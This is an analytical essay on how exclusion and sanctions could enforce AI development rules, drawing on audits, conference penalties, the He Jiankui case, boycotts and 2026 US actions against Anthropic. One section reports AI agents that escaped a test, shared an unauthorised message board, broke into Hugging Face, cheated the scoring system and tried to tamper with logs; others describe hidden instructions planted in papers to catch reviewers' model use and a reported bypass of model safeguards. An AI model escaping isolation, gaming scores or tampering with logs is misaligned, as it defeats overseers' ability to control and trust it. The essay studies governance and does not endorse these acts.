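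A new body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. This threat could be stronger than any threat to a developer, because an auditor without accreditation has little else to sell, like a certificate authority that browsers no longer trust. But the body would have to detect bad audits, and the AI industry's small size makes that harder. If inspectors repeat 20% of audits at random, they have a 96% chance of rechecking at least one false report from an auditor who falsifies 15, but a 36% chance if the auditor has only two clients and falsifies both reports. If clients pay for their audits, each would also provide half of that auditor's income.

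Developers need a reason to accept audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require an audit before they buy AI systems for sensitive uses such as health care and defence, and that insurers offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. Public buyers and insurers could then play the role that browser makers play on the web, because they are outside the industry, bear some of the losses when a product fails, and can switch to another supplier. For a developer with large government contracts, losing a clean audit report would be a real penalty. A developer that sells mainly to consumers could refuse the audit and lose little, unless the refusal itself carried a penalty.

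## Sanctions by research communities

AI developers depend on researchers as well as customers. They hire from university laboratories, send papers to the same conferences as academics and want other scientists' respect. Researchers can therefore penalize violators without waiting for a government. They can refuse to collaborate with them, reject their papers or grant applications, decline to hire them, or stop citing their work.

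Some conferences have written penalties into their rules. Under its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026), one of the most influential AI conferences, can revoke a paper's publication if its authors break the code of ethics. It can also remove them from reviewing, inform their employers and other conferences, and impose sanctions at future meetings. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) collects the names of people who break its ethics rules and may give them to other conferences and journals that ask, according to its *Peer-review Ethics*. A shared list can spread a penalty well beyond the conference that imposed it, much as FATF's grey list spreads penalties among banks.

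### What a retraction costs a scientist

When a journal retracts an article, often because of fraud or a serious mistake, it tells readers to disregard the article. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, measured how much a retraction damages the authors' reputation. They followed 376 American medical researchers who had a paper retracted and compared them with 759 who had published in the same journal issues.

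Azoulay and colleagues counted citations only to papers that the researchers had published before the retraction, about 70,000 in all. The quality of those papers could not change afterwards, so lost funding or less effort could not explain a fall in citations. They also left out papers on the same narrow topic as the retracted one, because other scientists might have lost interest in the whole topic.

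After a retraction, citations to a scientist's unrelated earlier work fell by 10.7% relative to a comparison group. The gap grew over time and showed no sign of closing. The fall was 17.6% when the cause was misconduct and 8.2% when it was an honest mistake. Among scientists guilty of misconduct, the most cited quarter seemed to lose more than the rest, but after honest mistakes there was little difference.

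Azoulay and colleagues attribute the pattern to readers revising their opinion of the author. Suppose readers are 90% sure that a scientist is reliable, and that unreliable scientists have papers retracted for mistakes six times as often as reliable ones. A retraction for a mistake then lowers readers' confidence to 60%. If retractions for misconduct are 25 times as common among unreliable scientists, a retraction for misconduct lowers it from 90% to 26%. An excellent reputation therefore protects somewhat against ambiguous evidence, but much less against clear proof of misconduct.

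This explanation doesn't fit the finding that misconduct caused about the same share of retractions among eminent scientists as among others. Readers may therefore be wrong to treat misconduct as such strong evidence against the eminent. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that cases involving famous scientists may get more publicity, or that scientists may deliberately punish famous cheats by citing them less.

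Researchers punished for misconduct can lose jobs and funding as well as citations. In 1987 the US National Institutes of Health censured Charles Glueck, a leading cholesterol researcher, for serious misconduct. He had to resign from the University of Cincinnati and never received the agency's funding again. But a hospital hired him as medical director in the same field, and he was still doing research in 2014.

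This evidence covers punishment after exposure and doesn't show whether the punishment deters fraud. Azoulay and colleagues could not observe the scientists who decided against cheating or the cheats who escaped notice. Journals retract only about one article in 10,000. If one article in 1,000 contained invented data, at most a tenth of those would be retracted. To deter a cheat who forfeited the gain when caught, the loss would then have to be at least nine times the gain. Undetected fraud probably brings large rewards, since other research has found that articles later retracted attract unusually many citations beforehand.

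If scientists lose almost half as much reputation for an honest mistake as for misconduct, an AI laboratory that discovers an accidental training error has some reason to keep quiet about it.

### A trap for careless reviewers

In 2026 ICML punished hidden violations of its rules on using language models in peer review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers detected them. The conference let some reviewers use language models for limited purposes, while others agreed not to use them at all. The organisers hid instructions in every paper that told any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance.

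The trap caught 506 reviewers using a language model after they had promised not to. They had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. Many had been designated to review on behalf of papers they had submitted, and ICML rejected 497 of those papers. It also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for using a model in more than half of their reviews. Most papers in this field have several authors, so the rejections must also have hurt co-authors who had broken no rule.

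Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one honest review at one in 10,000. The chance of catching a violator is less certain. In tests, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer who knew about the trap could easily avoid it. The trap still caught hundreds of people, although news of it was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that those caught were probably the most careless violators.

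The method worked because the organisers knew who wrote each review and supplied the document that a violator had to feed into the model. A conference has no similar access to a company's training run and can only examine the resulting paper, if the company submits one.

### He Jiankui and the people who knew

The best-known secret violation of a recent scientific norm became public in November 2018. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, China, had edited the DNA of human embryos, and a woman had given birth to twin girls from them. The edits were meant to disable a gene that HIV uses to infect people, and the twins could pass the changes on to their children.

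Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, writes that He Jiankui's experiment violated an international scientific consensus that the technology was not ready for this use. The written rules were less clear. According to Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, a committee of the American national academies concluded in 2017 that trials "might be permitted" under strict conditions, which it called "necessarily vague". Chinese regulations arguably prohibited the experiment. At a meeting in California early in 2017, He Jiankui said that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied to a hospital ethics committee for permission to edit embryos for a pregnancy.

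Ryan Ferrell, the scientist's publicist, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening before the public did. They included a Nobel laureate, several prominent American and Chinese scientists, business executives and at least one Chinese politician. Their reactions varied a good deal:

- Stephen Quake, a Stanford scientist who had supervised He Jiankui, advised against the experiment and later urged him to get proper ethical approval. On hearing of the pregnancy, Quake wrote, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"
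- Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped write the academies' report, spent at least half an hour explaining why the plan was wrong. Porteus assumed that this had worked, but the trial was already under way.
- Craig Mello, the Nobel laureate, objected that the experiment put the child's health at risk, and asked not to be "kept in the loop". Choi and Marchione (2019), in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*, report that Mello remained an adviser to He Jiankui's company for eight more months.
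- Steve Lombardi, a business consultant, raised ethical concerns but also looked for investors in a related company.

Kofler reports three common explanations for the silence. Some people were unsure what He Jiankui intended or believed they had talked him out of it. Some felt obliged to keep a confidence. Many said no global body could receive a complaint. The last excuse is the weakest because, as Kofler points out, these people could have told their deans, the National Institutes of Health or a scientific society. The first is more understandable. Porteus thought he had heard a bad plan rather than a confession, and scientists discuss many plans they never carry out.

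As in the Soviet weapons programme, the number of people who knew was a poor predictor of whether anyone would talk. Some learned of the experiment only days before everyone else, and others may have taken their colleagues' silence as a sign that nothing needed doing. They also risked little by staying silent. A medieval Icelander who sheltered an outlaw could be outlawed too, but Stanford cleared Quake, Porteus and a third researcher after a review whose details it did not release. Punishing people for what they knew, though, could give them a reason to ask not to be told any more, as Mello did.

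The news came out because He Jiankui wanted to make the births public, though it came out sooner than he intended. He had planned to announce them alongside a scientific paper, a month or two after an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong. But he had also posted a description of the project in an official Chinese registry of clinical trials. A reporter for MIT Technology Review found it and published the story just before the summit. He Jiankui then let the Associated Press report the births, released videos defending the work and presented his data in Hong Kong.

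More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a declaration calling He Jiankui's embryo-editing research "crazy", and he lost his university post and the leadership of his company. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*.

The threat of exclusion failed to deter him, apparently because he misjudged the penalty. Low odds of detection cannot explain his decision, since he intended to reveal the experiment himself. He told the summit's organisers that he had met all the criteria in the published guidelines, and the intensity of the criticism appeared to surprise him. A clearer rule and blunter warnings might have changed his mind. By contrast, an AI company that used a forbidden training method would not need to announce it.

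### Embryo editing since the scandal

Leading scientists still generally agree that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo yet, but several companies hope to make it possible. Undark reports that three startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, had this goal by 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin hopes to prove that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks.

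The scientific societies have responded with statements. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) announced three organisations' call for a worldwide pause on using genome editing to create children. They repeated the call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* that November, after news reports about the companies. The call has no legal force, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*.

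The technical argument for waiting may also weaken. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes research with a newer editing technique that might make it possible to engineer embryos. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist who helped organise the Hong Kong summit, told Undark that the technology was not ready but was "definitely getting there".

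Other restrictions probably matter more to the companies than scientists' disapproval. For about a decade, Congress has added a clause to its annual spending bills that stops the American drug regulator from considering trials with edited embryos. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, forbids companies that license its gene-editing tools to use them to make heritable changes in people. A company that breaks the terms could lose a tool it needs, which is a more concrete form of exclusion than a critical statement. The Broad can also defend its patents in court, which a conference or scientific society cannot do with its norms.

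Companies can also move. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and a founder of Bootstrap Bio has suggested testing gene editing on adults in a lightly regulated zone of Honduras. Origin says it will operate only in the United States. The places with the loosest rules could attract the most determined developers, much as bank deposits moved between tax havens.

Academic exclusion is a weaker threat to these companies than it was to He Jiankui, who needed a university post and wanted recognition from other scientists. A startup can raise money from investors such as Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who has backed Preventive. The scientific community has also not united against the companies. Preventive's team includes a fertility specialist from a university hospital and one of the inventors of an advanced editing method. However,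 Tie and others are arguing openly to change the rules, which suggests that they still see an advantage in getting permission.

### The boycott of KAIST

AI researchers have organised a boycott of their own. In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), South Korea's leading technical university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. A Korean newspaper reported that the centre would join the global competition to develop autonomous weapons. In response, more than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to its projects (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*).

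They promised to continue until the university's president, Sung-Chul Shin, assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Shin quickly replied that KAIST did not intend to develop such weapons and would not do so. The boycott was over by 9 April, five days after Conn's first report.

The KAIST boycott's organisers had the advantage of already knowing about the centre, so they did not have to detect it. Their demand was also specific, and KAIST could meet it without closing the centre or giving up its partner. Participants gave up little by joining, since few of them can have depended on KAIST for their own research.

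The boycotting researchers obtained a promise about future research, which outsiders would find much harder to observe than the opening of a centre. Their letter did not ask for inspections or regular reports, and the announcement that ended the boycott did not mention any or specify how much human control would count as "meaningful". If KAIST had never planned to build such weapons, as Shin said, the boycott may have produced a useful clarification without changing what the university did.

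KAIST's public assurance still has some value as a deterrent. Students and visiting researchers might notice forbidden work, and the assurance would make it harder for KAIST to claim afterwards that it had broken no rule. But the researchers who sought the assurance would have had more reason for confidence if they had asked for something they could check, such as a yearly list of the centre's projects.

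### When the excluded group supplies the reviewers

Two other organisations excluded researchers because of where they worked, not because of anything they had done. In May 2019 the American government restricted exports to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American professional body that publishes many leading journals, then barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers. The IEEE said it wanted to protect its volunteers and members from legal risk, according to Caixin's *IEEE Reverses Restrictions on Huawei Peer Review Participation* (2019).

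SiliconIndia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers* reports that the China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with the IEEE's publishing division. Ten Chinese professional societies also wrote a joint letter of protest, according to South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* (2019). On 2 June, IEEE (2019) announced that Huawei employees could review and edit papers again, after the American government told it that the export rules did not apply to its publishing.

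Even during the ban, Huawei's engineers could read the IEEE's published papers. American export rules exempt much published information and conferences open to the public. In its new guidance, the IEEE was still cautious about closed technical discussions, because the exemptions cover only what anybody can hear or read.

A similar dispute arose at NeurIPS in 2026. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the conference's new handbook, released on 23 March, barred anyone representing a sanctioned organisation from "services" such as peer review and publication. The handbook linked to a broad government database, so the rule seemed to exclude Huawei, the AI company SenseTime and many others.

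The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reports that the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, called for a boycott, and that the China Computer Federation urged its members not to submit papers or work with the conference. Some researchers outside China joined in. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no link to a sanctioned institution, refused to review papers, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

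The organisers backed down after four days. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and said it had linked to a much wider set of restrictions than it had to follow because of a misunderstanding with its lawyers. The corrected rule applies to a narrower list, which The Wire China describes as targeting drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

A boycott by Chinese researchers would have seriously hurt NeurIPS, which would have lost papers, reviewers and prestige. According to an analysis that The Wire China cites, China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor.

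But the protests may not have been decisive. In both cases the organisers discovered that the law did not require such a broad exclusion, so they could reverse it with little harm to themselves. If the law had required it, they would have had to choose between losing many Chinese researchers and moving the organisation out of American jurisdiction, as some critics of NeurIPS suggested.

The reversal didn't fully repair the damage. CAST said it still would not count papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 when assessing scientists' work. A Chinese scientist who had previously helped run the conference's reviewing told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers, for fear of harming their careers. National scientific bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese conferences how to make those events more competitive. If those conferences do become more competitive, Chinese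 researchers will have a better alternative to NeurIPS, and a later threat to exclude them from it will carry less weight.

An exclusion for proven misconduct might meet less resistance than one based on a person's employer, because it would affect fewer innocent people and the organisers could publish their evidence. However, Chinese researchers who remember the events of 2019 and 2026 may suspect political motives if a conference subject to American law accuses a Chinese laboratory of a violation they cannot check.

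### What researchers could withhold from AI developers

A conference has little power over a developer that keeps its most important methods secret. When a company publishes less, organisers have fewer papers to examine for signs of misconduct and fewer to refuse. An excluded company can also still read everyone else's work. It would probably lose less from exclusion than it could gain from a forbidden method, so even certain detection might not deter it.

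Conferences would also find it awkward to exclude the largest developers. The NeurIPS 2026 organising committee includes employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Some of them might support action against a rival or even their own employer, but a conference that excluded one of these companies would lose organisers and reviewers as well as authors.

Researchers have more leverage over recruitment than over conference talks, because a developer needs skilled staff more than it needs to give a talk. A person can also refuse a job without winning a vote or proving a violation to others. Public statements against AI companies could persuade some potential recruits to refuse jobs there, although the statements alone withhold nothing from the companies.

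A hiring boycott would work slowly. If 10% of a laboratory's researchers leave each year and it can replace only half of them, its research staff will still be about 90% of its original size after two years, which may be enough time to finish a forbidden project. Each person who refuses an offer also gives up a salary, and somebody else may take the job. The boycott would be more effective if it included specialists who are hard to replace, or if current employees joined it.

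The same dependence can discourage researchers from taking part in sanctions. A student who hopes to work for a developer, or a professor who relies on it for money or computing power, has a reason to give it the benefit of the doubt. A scientist can also object strongly to an experiment without cutting ties with the person behind it, as Mello did when he kept his role at He Jiankui's company.

Another option is to punish individuals instead of companies. An AI researcher's reputation follows them to their next job, so a threat to it might influence someone who would not care about a fine on their employer. But outsiders would need to know who made the decision to break the rules. Azoulay and colleagues studied 376 scientists and could clearly identify who was to blame in only 24 of their cases. They also cite research by Jin and colleagues, who found that when a team's paper was retracted,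 the junior authors often suffered badly while the senior ones mostly escaped. The same injustice could occur at a large AI laboratory if an engineer took the blame for a training method that an executive had approved.

Conferences could use their limited leverage better by asking precise questions. NeurIPS already requires authors to complete a checklist about their methods and reserves the right to investigate after publication. It could also ask authors who present a new model whether training rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. The answer would be hard to check at the time. But if an employee or a leaked record later contradicted it, the conference could act on a false statement by named authors without having to decide whether an informal norm had been binding.

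## Who decides to exclude, and why powerful members often stay

A conference that catches an author in a false statement can usually act alone, but the members of a club of governments or companies have to agree first. They may disagree about the evidence, the accused may have a vote, and each member may hope the others will do the punishing. A single government avoids these problems. In 2026 the United States twice cut off an AI developer unilaterally, though the developer had not hidden a violation in either case.

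### How sure the members should be

Suppose that excluding an innocent developer does 30 units of harm, mostly to the developer and its customers, while leaving a violator in the club does 10. Exclusion then does less harm on average than letting the developer stay only if the probability of guilt is above 30/(30 + 10), or 75%.

Suppose also that one developer in ten uses a forbidden training method, and that inspectors find a warning sign at 80% of those developers and 5% of the others. Among 1,000 developers, 80 guilty and 45 innocent ones would show the sign, so a developer that shows it has a 64% chance of being guilty. That is too low to justify exclusion but high enough to justify an inspection. If a needless inspection costs only 1, inspecting is worthwhile whenever the chance of guilt is above 9%. A second, equally reliable and independent sign would raise that chance to 97%, but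 reports from two informants who heard the same rumour are not independent.

Secret evidence is harder to use because most members cannot weigh it and have to judge the honesty of the government that presents it. The accused also cannot offer an innocent explanation for evidence it has not seen. British courts handle a similar problem with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who challenge secret evidence on a person's behalf but generally cannot discuss it with that person. A club could give this job to cleared experts from several countries, though a member that distrusted all those countries would still object.

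### Votes and vetoes

Taken literally, the consensus rule that protects India's waiver in the Nuclear Suppliers Group would also let a member block its own exclusion. Similarly, the United Nations can expel a country only if the Security Council recommends it, so each of the five permanent members can veto its own expulsion.

A club can instead disregard the vote of the accused. In January 1992 the governments in what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted a rule of "consensus minus one", and that July they used it to suspend Yugoslavia. But one ally of the accused can still block a decision under such a rule. The European Union can suspend a member's voting rights only if all the other governments agree that the member has seriously and persistently breached the union's values. When the European Commission began this procedure against Poland in 2017, Hungary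 promised to block it, and the governments never held that vote.

Suppose nine members independently judge a tenth that has broken the rules, and each has a 90% chance of voting to exclude it. All nine will do so only 39% of the time, but at least six will do so 99% of the time. If each member also has a 20% chance of voting to exclude an innocent developer, six or more will do so only 0.3% of the time. Under these assumptions, a two-thirds rule looks much better than unanimity. In practice, however, members may all rely on the same inspection report or follow the same ally. One error could then produce all the votes needed to exclude an innocent developer.

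### Why each member leaves the punishing to others

Even members that agree on the verdict may not want to enforce it. For example, ten members might trade with a violator. Each one that stops trading loses 4 but makes violations less attractive, which is worth 1 to every member, including itself. Stopping therefore leaves that member 3 worse off.

| Members that stop trading | Result for each of them | Result for each of the others | Total for the club |
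|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 54 |
| 10 | 6 | – | 60 |

The club gains most if all ten stop. But whatever the others do, each member is better off by 3 if it keeps trading, so nobody stops. The temptation may be greater in reality, because a member that keeps trading can also take the business the others gave up.

To address this, Trager and colleagues propose that a member that trades with an uncertified country should risk losing its own certificate. In the example, any penalty above 3 would be enough to deter that trade. But the members would also have to impose this penalty, and each would have the same reason to leave it to the others.

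The incentives change if exclusion works only when every supplier takes part. Suppose stopping trade costs each of the ten members 4, and each gains 10 if all of them stop but nothing otherwise. Once all have stopped, nobody wants to start again, because a member that did would save 4 but lose 10. But a member that is 90% sure that each of the other nine will stop has only a 39% chance of seeing them all do so, so it expects to gain 3.9 from an action that costs 4. With three members instead of ten, the chance is 81% and the expected gain is 8.1. The concentration of the chip industry is therefore another advantage for a club that wants to withhold chips.

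Members also lose a lot by excluding a powerful violator. If each member in the first example lost 12 by ending its trade with a large violator, the club would lose 120 in total and gain only 100 from the exclusion. Even a united club would then be better off keeping the violator.

### The Pentagon's label

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Defense Department ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

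The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but objected to a supplier having a veto over the military. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without restrictions.

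Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, though departments such as Defense had up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. His formal letter of 3 March was much narrower and excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

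Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the government's reasons in a memo. He argued that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He considered this risk unacceptable because Anthropic had insisted on limits stricter than the law, sought what he called an approval role in operations, questioned how the military had used Claude, and become hostile in the press.

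Anthropic replied that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Amodei had also offered to help the department switch suppliers. The government later conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and instead cited a loss of trust in the company.

Many agencies removed Claude within days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the label, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the label left the vast majority of them unaffected. In court, however, Anthropic said that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The statements are compatible because the revenue estimate assumed that all the restrictions would stand, including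 Hegseth's ban on all business with contractors. A preliminary injunction on 26 March limited the immediate damage. Trade associations complained that their members, whom nobody had accused of anything, had to rework products containing Claude.

Two courts then reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed out that the government had kept negotiating after announcing the label and was discussing uses for Anthropic's new Mythos model. The government maintained that it would have seen the same risk even if Anthropic had never spoken publicly.

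The government had also labelled Anthropic under a second law. Challenges to that label go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations.

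The judges disagreed about whether a supplier must have bad intentions to count as a supply chain risk. The majority held that the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the industry association CCIA. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop deception and sabotage. CCIA, which had backed Anthropic in court, considers the majority's reading a threat to any supplier that openly enforces its contract terms.

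On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Lawfare contributor Samuel Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

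### The June export-control order

The second exclusion, by the Commerce Department, was even faster. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards, on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds as a power to control new technologies essential to national security and the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. An administration official said the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’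 order* (2026). Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern a factual basis, but knew of no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world.

Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the concern, and that officials had described only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that probably no developer could make safeguards impossible to bypass. It called the order a misunderstanding but complied.

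Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

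On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at about 100. The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, and wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks".

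The order may have pushed Anthropic to make real improvements, or the government may have retreated from an overreaction. Outsiders cannot tell which without the technical evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted in June that the government had not published the order or explained why it had singled out Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers suspected the order was further punishment for the Pentagon dispute, while others thought the government had simply believed Anthropic's own warnings about how dangerous Mythos was.

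Both actions were much faster than a FATF grey-listing. But the government did not accuse Anthropic of a hidden violation in either case. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in its contracts, and when it released Fable 5, it had said that someone would probably get around the safeguards eventually.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

No government or supplier is publicly known to have cut OpenAI off after its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and believed it was running them in isolation.

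OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at its offices and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 AI agents, which should have been unable to communicate, had shared an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive was apparently to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat throughout the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

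The investigators described what the agents did, but a club would also want to know whether OpenAI had been careless. OpenAI chose the period they examined, 7 to 13 July, and could remove material from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important except where the report notes it. METR later called for investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. According to The Decoder, a full inquiry could take weeks or months and would require much deeper access.

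The main public penalty so far has been a lawsuit, which California filed against OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A judgment could take years, but OpenAI will be able to see the evidence and answer it.

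The US government may have punished Anthropic because it disliked the company and spared OpenAI because it needed it. OpenAI had announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, so excluding OpenAI would have hurt the government more. But other explanations are possible. OpenAI disclosed the incident and let investigators in, and the break-in happened during a test rather than through a product on sale. Also, no agreed rule made exclusion the penalty for losing control of a model.

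### The November statement against Anthropic

Anthropic also faced a penalty that did not deny it access to anything. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised its decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026) reports that the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

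Anthropic has long defended its strategy by arguing that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. The signatories objected to conduct that anyone could see, so they did not need inspectors or secret evidence. But unlike the researchers who boycotted KAIST, they did not jointly refuse to work with their target.

The statement could still hurt Anthropic if customers, recruits or investors acted on it. The company had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. A lower share price could eventually indicate damage to its reputation, but investors were also considering the court ruling on the Pentagon's label, so the statement's effect would be hard to isolate. No published figures connect the loss of any customer, employee or investor to the statement.

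The two kinds of pressure also pushed Anthropic in different directions. In March the government penalised the company in a dispute over restrictions it refused to remove, and in November the signatories criticised it for dropping commitments.

### Political exclusion and the case for discretion

In the earlier example of false accusations, the club excludes 40% of violators and 5% of honest developers. Violating adds 10.5 to a developer's expected loss, just enough to deter a violation worth 10. If every developer also faces a 30% chance of exclusion for political reasons, the threat of punishment matters only in the other 70% of cases, because a club cannot exclude a developer twice. Violating then adds only 7.35 to the expected loss, which is too little to deter the violation.

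The effect is worse if caution makes political exclusion more likely. A developer that watched the March dispute might raise fewer objections with the government, and one that watched the June order might say less about what its models can do. Employees of several leading AI companies similarly warned, in a brief supporting Anthropic, that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. By making people less open, exclusion could make hidden violations harder to find.

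Supporters of discretion reply that officials often have to act before they can prove anything. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the label, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war. Discretion also helps where nobody has written a suitable rule. Just Security suggested that, without broader safety regulation, the Commerce Department might have had no option but private, one-off orders.

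This is a good argument for acting early against a serious danger. If failing to stop a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly suspending a safe one, a government should suspend a model that has a 1% chance of being dangerous. But 99 of every 100 suspensions at that probability would fall on developers whose models were safe. Such suspensions may prevent a disaster, but they give developers little reason to follow a rule, since compliance hardly protects them from suspension.

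Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process "grounded in technical facts". A law could allow emergency suspensions on weak evidence but end them after a few weeks unless officials proved a violation. The developer would be able to see the case against it and respond. The June order lasted about as long as such a suspension might, but the March label had no end date.

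## Rewarding disclosure, penalising refused inspections and readmitting violators

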